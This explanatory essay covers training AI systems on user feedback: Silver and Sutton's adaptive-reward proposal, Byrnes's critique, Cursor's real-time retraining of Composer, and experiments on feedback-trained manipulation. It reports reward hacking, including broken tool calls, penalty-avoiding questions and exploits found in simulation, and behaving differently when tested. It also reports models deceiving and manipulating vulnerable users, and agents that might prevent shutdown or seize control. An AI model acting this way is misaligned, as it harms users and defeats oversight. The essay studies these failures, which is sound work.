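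Measurements from 2026 are less encouraging about the industry as a whole. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend since 2024. Willison quotes Anthropic's figures on conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was among three that had grown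 worse.

These results are hard to put on one scale because a model can give one-sided arguments without praising anyone, and it can become less one-sided while praising people more. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviewed earlier measurements and found that researchers defined sycophancy in different ways and almost never asked people whether they found the answers sycophantic.

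## The Silver and Sutton proposal: a reward function revised by user feedback

In the same month that OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, Silver and Sutton proposed that user feedback should revise the reward function itself instead of serving as one signal among several. The proposal is part of their case for an "era of experience", in which agents would learn mostly from the results of their own actions and surpass human abilities.

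### Judging results instead of advice

Silver and Sutton call the advance ratings used in RLHF "human prejudgement", and believe that relying on them usually caps an agent's performance. As evidence, they cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and discovered strategies that changed how people play. They also cite AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs, generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

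The ceiling may be higher than this argument suggests, since people can often recognize a good result that they could not have produced. AlphaZero and AlphaProof also had indisputable rewards, because the rules of a game determine who wins and a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never progressed to open-ended problems, such as improving somebody's fitness, where many rewards are possible and all of them seem ill-defined.

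Grounded signals are meant to close the gap. A language tutor could earn reward from exam results, a climate agent from measured carbon dioxide, and an agent designing materials from tensile strength in a simulator. People's reports also count if they describe what has already happened, such as whether a cake was tasty or how tired the user felt after exercising, because someone who has eaten the cake knows something that an expert can't learn from the recipe.

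A grounded signal can still be a poor measure of what the user wants. Silver and Sutton's possible signals include profit, sales and likes, as well as health metrics and error rates. Likes are grounded because they are events in the world, but users gave GPT-4o plenty of approval for bad advice. Many of those ratings were also close to prejudgement, because users had read the advice but not yet tried it.

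An agent that pursued a single signal would be hard to steer towards whatever a user asked for, so the proposal has a neural network combine signals and lets user feedback adjust the network. The network takes as input the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. In April 2025, Silver described on Google DeepMind's podcast how a health goal might develop. The system might begin with resting heart rate, then add anxiety after the user says it matters too. Silver hopes that a very small amount of human data can direct a vast amount of learning from experience.

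### Two nested problems

Silver and Sutton describe this as a bilevel optimization, but they give no equations and no algorithm. One way to write it uses $\phi$ for the weights of the reward network. At the lower level, the agent learns the policy that earns the most reward under the current weights:

$$\pi_\phi \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_\phi(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

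At the upper level, an outer process chooses the weights that lead to the best feedback:

$$\max_{\phi}\ U(\pi_\phi), \qquad U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t u_t\right],$$

where $u_t$ is the feedback that the user gives at step $t$.

The user never sees $\phi$, only what the assistant does. A change in the reward can therefore affect feedback only by changing the policy, and the chain rule splits its effect into two factors:

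$$\frac{dU}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial \pi}\cdot\frac{d\pi_\phi}{d\phi}.$$

The first factor is how feedback changes with behaviour, which the outer process can estimate from ratings. The second is how the trained policy changes with the reward. If the outer process treated the policy as fixed, the second factor would be zero, and it would never revise the reward.

The policy's response is hard to estimate. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the standard formula requires second derivatives of the agent's objective, which take a great deal of computation to estimate from experience. Two policies can also earn the same reward but please the user to different degrees, so the outer process must account for which one the agent will learn. A developer could avoid computing the second derivatives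 by changing the reward slightly, retraining the assistant and asking the user again, but a fitness user might need weeks to judge each change.

### A successful correction and a bad one

Three invented fitness plans show how the loop can work or fail. Plan A demands long walks at dawn, so the user loses sleep. Plan B is moderate. In plan C, the assistant suggests a short stroll and sends flattering messages, which the user likes.

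| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Change in sleep (hours) | Liked messages | User's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose the reward at first counts only steps. Plan A scores 6, plan B 3 and plan C 1, so the assistant chooses A, and the tired user gives it a rating of 2. The outer process then adds sleep to the reward with a weight of 3. Plan A's score falls to $6 - 3 \times 1.5 = 1.5$, so the assistant switches to B, which the user rates 4. The correction succeeds without the user having to explain that sleep was the problem.

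The outer process next tries a weight of 1 on liked messages. Plan C's score rises from 1 to 5, while B stays at 3. The assistant switches to C, the rating rises to 5, and the outer process keeps the change. The user now walks a third as far as under plan B. Both revisions were improvements if judged only by the ratings.

A designer might respond by removing liked messages from the available signals. Plan C then can't beat plan B as long as the weights on steps and sleep are positive, because C involves fewer steps and no more sleep. But a neural network can also learn negative weights. If the reward subtracts one point for every thousand steps, C scores −1, B −3 and A −6, so the assistant would again choose C.

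The outer process could find that reward quite easily. When the agent always picks the plan with the highest score, the rating stays at 2 until the weight on sleep reaches 2, then jumps to 4. Small adjustments below that point don't change the rating, so they give the process no guidance. Researchers often smooth out such jumps by having the agent choose each plan with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. The slope of the average rating with respect to a weight is then the covariance between the signal it multiplies and the rating. With a weight of 1 on steps and 3 on sleep, the agent chooses plan B 74 percent of the time, and the average rating is 3.77. The slope is 0.44 for sleep, 0.49 for liked messages and −1.12 for steps, so lowering the weight on steps would raise the average rating fastest.

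The loop can recover from plan C if the user eventually notices the lack of progress. If C's rating falls to 3 after a few months, B becomes the best-rated plan again, which can prompt the outer process to return to it. If the user enjoys the messages and never checks their fitness, nothing prompts that change.

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton offer a second reading of the loop, in which human feedback is the agent's single overall reward and the network is an internal reward that the agent builds to help it earn that feedback. On this reading, pleasing the user becomes the agent's objective, and flattery is a direct way to achieve it. If a separate process updates the network instead, a developer can correct the agent by inspecting the proposed weights and rejecting any that reward flattery.

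### A working algorithm with a scripted teacher

Researchers have built related systems. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, trained simulated robots while learning a reward from comparisons. Their upper level does not maximize satisfaction. It looks for a reward that predicts which of two clips of behaviour a teacher will prefer:

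$$\min_{\phi}\ -\,\mathbb{E}_{(d_w,\,d_l)\sim \pi_\phi}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(d_w) - R_\phi(d_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $d_w$ is the preferred clip, $d_l$ the other one, and $R_\phi(d)$ the sum of the rewards in clip $d$. This is the reward-model loss from RLHF, except that the clips come from the policy that the reward itself produces. Changing $\phi$ therefore changes both the scores and the clips that the teacher will compare. The loss can fall because the reward predicts preferences better, or because it leads the policy towards behaviour whose comparisons are easier to predict.

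To estimate the policy's response, Saxena and colleagues give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. The best policy then chooses actions with probabilities

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto e^{Q_\phi(s,a)/\tau},$$

where $Q_\phi(s,a)$ is the total future reward, bonus included, that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. The three-plan example used the same rule, with $\tau = 1$ and a single choice. If the algorithm knows how $Q_\phi$ changes with $\phi$, it knows how the policy changes. It estimates this by treating the derivative of the reward as if it were a reward and adding it up over future steps. This avoids a table of second derivatives, which for their policy network of 2.6 million parameters would have about 7 trillion entries.

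They tested the method on a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. Each run lasted 500,000 steps, and the teacher made only 500 comparisons. Every 20,000 steps, the algorithm selected new pairs of 50-step clips for the teacher to compare, favouring pairs on which its three reward networks disagreed. On both tasks, over five runs, the robots earned more true reward than robots trained with an earlier bilevel method. The result supports Silver's hope that a small amount of feedback can direct a lot of learning, at least when the feedback is reliable.

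The teacher was a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so fatigue, changes of mind and flattery could not affect its choices. The experiment therefore has no equivalent of plan C. Learning to predict preferences would not remove the problem with plan C either, since a user who prefers C to B trains the network to score C higher.

The mathematical guarantees are also limited. Under the assumptions of Saxena and colleagues, their algorithm approaches a reward that small changes cannot improve, up to some approximation error, but a very different reward might be much better. Zeng and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent with no bonus for randomness, but halving the error then multiplies the experience required in their bound by about 1,000, compared with about 8 with the bonus. Real problems may need less experience than these bounds suggest. Their tests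 used a small grid world and a small language model that learned to write happy tweets.

### The authors' safety case

Silver and Sutton accept that their approach increases some risks. Because people would have fewer chances to intervene, agents would have to meet "a high bar of trust and responsibility". They also expect agents to come to reason in ways that do not resemble human language, which could make the agents harder to interpret. Both changes would make it harder for people to notice that something needs correcting.

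Silver and Sutton weigh these risks against two main benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, for instance after a hardware failure or during a pandemic. More importantly, they argue, it could recognize that its behaviour is causing concern or distress and change course. They also see a benefit in slow physical experiments, which may delay AI progress.

The other benefit is that the reward function can change too. Silver and Sutton use the example of Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that maximizes paperclip production. With an adaptable reward, signs of human concern could lead to a revision "before paperclip production consumes all of the Earth's resources". They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and adjust them when somebody exploits them. As with human goal-setting, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

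On the podcast, the presenter Hannah Fry pointed out a similar problem, that an agent told to minimize a user's resting heart rate could bring it to zero. Silver replied that the user could report feeling uncomfortable, and the system would then choose a different combination of measurements. He did not claim to have the answers and said that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

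The reply works for harms that build up slowly and that the user can feel. Plan A causes this kind of harm, so the feedback loop has an advantage over a frozen reward model there. Fry's example is harder, because a user whose heart has stopped cannot send feedback. The paperclip case ends well only if the outer process attributes people's distress to the paperclips and the whole correction is complete before the agent does anything irreversible.

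An agent that detects a user's distress might change its plan or merely reassure the user. Silver and Sutton suggest giving agents a world model, which predicts the consequences of possible actions, including how a user's heart rate will change and what the user will say next. These predictions would help an agent find a better plan, but they would also help it find the most effective reassurance. Similarly, an agent that learns to work around a broken hardware component might also learn to work around a deliberate restriction.

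### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the plan would produce agents that are indifferent to human welfare. Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that such agents are likely to become very powerful but disagrees about their rewards. An agent that maximizes steps, sleep and heart-rate targets could force the user to exercise and prevent anybody from switching it off. It could also attach the step tracker to a paint shaker or drug the user to increase sleep. An agent with a five-year goal of teaching somebody Spanish could amass money to pay for tutors or bribe the examiner. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to extract positive feedback by force.

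Byrnes anticipates the objection that the bilevel loop would change such a reward. He imagines a user with two buttons, one for good and one for bad, whose presses train a small system inside the reward function. The system sets coefficients on 100 signals, such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". If a powerful agent would behave dangerously when maximizing any of these combinations, a better way of choosing among them does not help.

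Suppose the assistant in the fitness example has two more options. In plan D, it attaches the tracker to a paint shaker and records 50,000 steps. In plan E, it does nothing and records none. Neither plan affects sleep or produces liked messages. If the reward is a weighted sum of these signals, plan B scores higher than plan E only if steps have a positive weight. But any positive weight on steps makes plan D score higher than plan B. No choice of weights therefore makes the assistant pick plan B, however many honest ratings the user provides.

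Adding more signals could fix plan B. If the network also measured heart rate during the steps, the paint shaker trick would no longer work. Byrnes doubts that such repairs ever end, because after each one the agent looks for the nearest strategy that the new reward still permits. Whether it finds one depends on how many signals it can fake at once, which depends on how capable it is.

The argument holds if every possible reward is dangerous, but Byrnes does not prove this. He instead challenges readers to write down a reward function and promises to explain how an agent could exploit it. He also thinks that some reward function would probably make an AI both highly capable and compassionate. A flexible enough network might be able to represent that function, in which case the difficulty would be finding it through user feedback. The three-plan example suggests that this would be hard even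 without any snakes, because the outer process moves towards whatever users rate highly. However, Byrnes suspects that the human brain's reward function, the best available model for compassion, depends partly on what a person is thinking. The network that Silver and Sutton describe receives only the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, so it could not represent a good reward function if that function must also depend on the agent's thoughts.

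Where training starts also matters a great deal. Byrnes accepts that today's language models are often kind because they acquire most of their behaviour from human writing. An agent that learns everything from reward would not inherit that kindness. Silver and Sutton do not rule out starting from human data, as AlphaProof did. But Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which has raised $1.1 billion to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. Its investors Huang and Lin describe a system with no pre-training in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that also invested, describes agents that learn beyond human-generated data. None of these accounts explains what reward the agents will maximize or how people will correct it.

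Sutton has questioned such worries more generally. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he pointed out that the AIs people fear do not exist yet and asked whether the machines themselves are a threat or people project the threat onto them. Byrnes replies that the case for learning from experience also depends on reasoning about machines that nobody has built.

### Limited optimization and short horizons

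The objection applies when an agent maximizes its reward, but a reward can be useful long before then, as it was early in the gold-model experiments. If an assistant can choose only among plans A, B and C, or cannot yet think of plan D, a reward with positive weights on steps and sleep can lead it to plan B. The case for gradual correction is strongest in these situations, because users can report problems while the agent's mistakes are still small.

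The existing algorithms, however, make it harder to limit optimization. Zeng and colleagues explain that earlier methods often train the policy almost to its optimum before each change to the reward. Their own method updates both in a single loop, but the reward has to change more slowly than the policy learns. Otherwise, each reward would be evaluated using the behaviour of a policy that had not yet adapted to it. A safe loop would instead need the reward to change before the policy has had time to exploit it.

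A developer could instead use the KL penalty from RLHF to keep the policy close to familiar behaviour, which would make the objection much weaker. But the penalty also discourages the unfamiliar strategies that Silver and Sutton want agents to discover. Byrnes also objects to relying on limits because people would be trying to contain an agent that still has bad motives while it becomes more capable. He expects trial and error to fail once an agent can plan around being corrected.

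Shortening the agent's horizon removes some of the danger. Suppose an assistant normally earns a reward of 1 per day. It could instead earn nothing for ten days while it gains control of its own settings, then earn 2 per day indefinitely. The second option is worth $2\gamma^{10}$ times as much as the first. With a daily discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the ratio is 1.81, so the assistant gets more reward by taking control. With 0.9, the ratio is 0.70, and it does better by carrying on as normal. Byrnes agrees that a reward for improving fitness over the next hour might reduce the incentive to disempower people.

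But a short horizon does nothing to prevent the paint shaker or the flattering messages, because both raise the reward on the first day. It also rules out plans that lower the reward at first and raise it later, such as a week of rest before harder training. Silver and Sutton consider such plans one of the main advantages of learning from experience. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a compromise called MONA, in which the agent pursues only immediate reward but an overseer approves or rejects each step with the long term in mind. Byrnes finds this too limiting for very capable AI. MONA also relies again on the overseer's advance judgment, which brings back the limit that Silver and Sutton wanted to remove.

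## Cursor's Composer: a coding agent retrained on users' reactions

Silver and Sutton reported no experiment with their loop, but the company Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, already retrains its coding agent several times a day on how users respond to its work. The agent, Composer, is a language model that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the retraining works.

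### From suggestions to a five-hour cycle

Cursor first tried the method on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion is worth on average

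$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best to show nothing when the chance is below 25 percent. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size. The retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher.

Composer's work is harder to judge than a single suggestion. Cursor trains the agent mainly in simulation. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. A simulation can reproduce the programmer's computer quite faithfully but can't do the same for the programmer, so Jackson and colleagues turned to real users.

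Each cycle starts when Cursor serves a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, to its users. The company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from their interactions. Software in the editor records how people respond, a data pipeline converts the responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the weights. Cursor then evaluates the new version on several tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the engineers find no significant regression, they deploy the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours.

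The speed keeps the training data close to the current model's behavior. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older checkpoint's data would increase the risk of overoptimization, just as old comparisons do for a frozen reward model. Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress.

Cursor has not published the reward formula, but *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz, 2026) explains how the company measures users' reactions when it compares versions of the software around the model. One measure, the "Keep Rate", is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's replies and treats moving on to the next feature as a sign of success and pasting in an error message as a sign of failure. Both measures concern a result the user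 has seen, so they are closer to Silver and Sutton's grounded signals than to an opinion a rater gives before seeing the result.

### What the reactions are worth

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted 2.28 percent more often after real-time training. Users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13 percent less often, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error. Persistence and satisfaction are very close to what the training presumably rewarded, so the test mainly shows that training on users' reactions improved those reactions. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had the same weakness.

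An experiment at Alibaba provides a more independent check. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used a language model to label users' reactions in 125,528 recorded sessions between a coding assistant and the company's senior engineers. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6 percent of reactions were neutral, 20.0 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. When code worked, engineers usually made their next request without praising it.

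The researchers then trained a model to become more likely than a frozen copy of itself to produce work that had drawn positive reactions, and less likely to produce work that had drawn negative ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, the model solved 59.8 percent of tasks, compared with 54.2 percent for a model that imitated the same sessions without regard to the reactions. On an internal benchmark, the scores were 28.1 and 14.8 percent. SWE-bench runs tests on the repaired code, so the gain there cannot come from pleasing users. Reactions evidently contain useful information about whether code works. But the model trained on a fixed set of recorded sessions, so it could not change its behaviour to collect better reactions. Composer can do so every few hours, and it found at least two ways to raise its reward without doing better work.

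### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. On a task with a 20 percent chance of success, a proper attempt earns $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, while a broken call counts for nothing because Cursor discarded the example. Training made the failed attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, the actions it left alone, including broken calls, became more likely without being rewarded. On a task with an 80 percent chance of success, a proper attempt earns 0.6 on average, so training reinforced it. This would explain why the broken calls turned up on hard tasks in particular.

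The engineers fixed the reward by including broken calls as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call now gets a reward of −1, so a proper attempt is better if it has any chance of success.

### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues explain that the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward function. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply. The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilized.

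Cursor has not said what the quirk was. A reward that penalizes bad edits but gives no credit for good ones would have this effect. If a rejected edit scores −1 and a kept edit scores 0, an edit with a 90 percent chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.1. Asking a question scores 0, so it is still the better choice. If a kept edit scores 1, the same edit has an expected reward of 0.8, and asking is better only when the chance of the edit being kept is below half.

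Tab's reward is also zero when the model does nothing, and this worked as intended. A programmer loses little when Tab makes no suggestion, but still needs a change they have asked Composer to make.

To a user, Composer's questions would have looked like the caution of an assistant unsure of its user's goal. In an assistance game, such an assistant asks because the answer will help it choose what to do, as the Minecraft building assistant discussed later does. Composer asked because doing so avoided penalties. The two kinds of assistant behave differently when a request is clear but difficult, such as repairing a crash that happens once in a thousand runs. The user's answer will not make the repair easier, so an assistant that wants information has no reason to ask, but one avoiding penalties does, and it has the same reason to ask again after the user replies. A developer who counted clarifying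 questions as evidence of deference would have mistaken this exploit for an improvement.

### Engineers as the upper level

Users' reactions automatically changed Composer's policy but not its reward function, which engineers changed by hand. Users could not remove the rule that discarded broken calls, however they responded. An engineer had to notice the behaviour, trace it to the rule and rewrite the rule. Cursor's engineers therefore did the job of the outer process in Silver and Sutton's loop, but they did not have to pursue higher feedback.

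The company works the same way in simulation. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, staff watch for new behaviours during training and occasionally add rewards to counter them. For example, they saw the model start leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments and at times stop using any tool except the terminal. Some of the monitoring is automatic. Heule and Katz describe alerts for when tool errors rise well above the usual rate for a given tool and model, and a weekly job in which an AI agent searches the logs and files tickets. People still decide which quantities to track and what values are good.

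Having engineers at the upper level protects against the flattering fitness plan from the previous section, because they can reject a change that raises ratings for a bad reason. Once they correct the reward, the fast cycle starts to carry the correction into the policy within hours, much sooner than if a developer had to schedule a new training run. However, an exploit can persist until someone notices it, and Composer can go through several checkpoints in a day. Cursor has not said how long either exploit lasted.

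### Which exploits become bug reports

Jackson and colleagues admit that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time training, because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores reactions. They also think it is harder to get away with, because each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and will object.

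Their own examples support only part of this. Engineers noticed the clarifying questions because they were tracking the editing rate, and training had been reinforcing the questions despite any annoyance they caused. Jackson and colleagues reason that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but an exploit is a case where it doesn't. An exploit therefore produces a bug report only if a user can see the problem and reacts in a way the system records, or if a dashboard happens to measure it.

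A user who saw only the finished feature would not notice some exploits, and so would not complain about them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes simulated tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and reverse-engineered its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a library's interface. Cursor found these exploits by using AI agents as monitoring tools.

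Other harms build up in code that users willingly keep. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from tools that scan code for likely faults rose by 30 percent and the code's complexity rose by 41 percent, and both increases lasted. They also found that these problems slowed later development. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, before the Composer models existed, so the result is not evidence about real-time training. It does show why the persistence of edits is an incomplete measure, since needlessly complicated code can work and stay in place for months while counting as a success.

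Cursor could add a complexity score to the reward, but Jackson and colleagues mention that models learn to game such a score by splitting code into artificially small functions.

The evaluations before each deployment are a second safeguard, though they also run in simulated sessions. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulation, trying tricks to get a better reward. A test in such an environment may therefore reveal cheating that users would never encounter, or miss behaviour that appears only with users.

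### Longer tasks

Most Composer sessions are short, and the agent gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with the user returning every few hours or less often. They expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of one edit.

Rarer feedback would undermine the fast cycle. If a task takes six hours and Cursor releases a checkpoint every five, it will have replaced the model before the user reacts to the model's work. Cursor would have to slow the cycle or train on data from an older model, which it built the cycle to avoid. Users would also catch mistakes later. Someone who checks each edit can reject a bad design decision immediately, but after six hours the agent may have built everything else on that decision.

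A verdict on the whole task also gives little information about which step went wrong. Cursor gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that does not exist, receives an error and carries on with hundreds of valid calls. That one mistake hardly affects the final reward. Penalizing broken calls worked on short tasks, but a penalty applied only through the final reward would therefore have less effect as tasks grew longer. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. It then trained the model to act without the hint as it would have with it. This correction is precise, but the developer chooses which faults to target, and the user need not have noticed them.

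Another option is to train a model to predict the missing reactions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a critic on records of people working with coding agents, using 24 features of the agent's behaviour and any available human feedback. On SWE-bench tasks where the choice of attempt could matter, using the critic to pick the best of eight attempts beat picking at random by 15.9 points. A developer could use such a critic as the reward instead of waiting for users to react. But the critic is a learned reward model, and an agent trained against it for long enough could exploit its errors, as the policies in the gold-model experiments did. The Qwen Team decided against distilling its users' reactions into a reward model for this reason.

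## When training on feedback teaches a model to influence the feedback

An assistant can raise its ratings by giving better advice or by influencing the people who rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on ratings leads language models to influence users in harmful ways. Their models learned to encourage addictions, lie about failed bookings and agree with extreme political views. In one experiment, a model gave dangerous advice only to the few users who would reward it.

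### Ratings from simulated users

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that had already had safety training. In most settings, a second copy of the model played the users and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues prepared about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

| Setting | Situation | What the assistant learned |
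|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user describes a problem such as gambling, theft or drug use and wants approval | To encourage the behaviour and leave out its consequences |
| Booking-assistance | A booking tool fails, but the user cannot see the error | To claim success, ask for more details or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks so that the user goes ahead |
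| Political-questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In each round of training, the current model held 160 conversations. The ten with the highest ratings became thumbs-up examples, and the ten with the lowest became thumbs-down examples. The KTO algorithm then made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. KTO suits thumbs ratings because it does not need two answers to the same question. The next round began with the updated model, and training continued until the ratings levelled off.

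The model behaved well at first, apart from some action-advice cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and described the theft as a temporary loan. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training.

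### Finding the susceptible 2 percent

Not everyone in therapy would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into "gameable" ones, who rated encouragement highly, and others who preferred sound advice. The assistant could read notes on each user's background and character. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, it learned to encourage them while treating nearly everyone else appropriately.

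Some invented ratings show why this raises the average rating. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 3 and honest advice 8. If 2 percent of users are gameable, honest advice for everyone gets an average rating of $0.02 \times 4 + 0.98 \times 8 = 7.92$, and encouragement for everyone gets 3.12. Encouraging only the gameable users gets 8.02, the highest average possible. A developer watching the average would see it rise by a tenth of a point while 2 percent of users received dangerous advice. With these ratings, encouragement has the higher expected rating whenever the assistant's estimate of the probability that a user is gameable is above 50 percent.

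The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which might have made them too easy to identify. In a follow-up, the two groups of users differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted some caution. In another version, the opening situations were identical, so the model had to identify gameable users from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the rest.

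Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. The trained models often scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks as before training, and when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the scores did not differ. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 reached enough people to cause a public outcry, but when a model misleads only one user in fifty, the rest have no reason to complain.

Reading the model's reasoning did not solve the problem either. Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had included no written reasoning. Some of the reasoning also described strategies for manipulating the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so it is weak evidence about the model's intentions.

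### Mitigations that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round. Even when this data made up 75 percent of the training examples, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. But it improved the models' benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the mitigation worked.

They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried training the assistant against the removed conversations. These filters often helped, but none was best in every setting. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter flagged most harmful replies, but the assistant still learned to produce such replies from the borderline examples that remained.

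In the booking-assistance task, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception. Users who are talked out of a trip may never suspect anything, because they won't arrive to find that they have no ticket.

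### Later models and real users

The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show how often it would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for harmful choices to reliably lead to better ratings. They thought repeating the experiments with real users would be too costly and possibly unethical. The models they used also date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

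Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, extended the work to 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They also simulated the users, half of whom were gameable, and measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than others. In therapy-talk, this gap tended to be smaller for larger models (rank correlation −0.84), but in action-advice (0.81) and political-questions (0.72) it tended to be bigger.

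In therapy-talk, the model was told that it was a therapist and that certain users were vulnerable, while in action-advice it was a general chatbot and had to notice that a user's message sought validation. When the researchers changed action-advice to resemble therapy-talk in these respects, the correlation moved close to that in therapy-talk. Larger models apparently respond more cautiously to an explicit warning but are also better at detecting and exploiting an unstated weakness.

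Safety training gave some protection in therapy-talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Eshuijs and colleagues used a training method that compares five replies to the same prompt, so it can reinforce only behaviour that the model already produces fairly often. The earlier method selected the best ten of 160 conversations, which gave a rare harmful reply more chance of influencing training. Even so, one 4-billion-parameter model that showed no gap before training ended up with a larger one than the two smallest models in its family.

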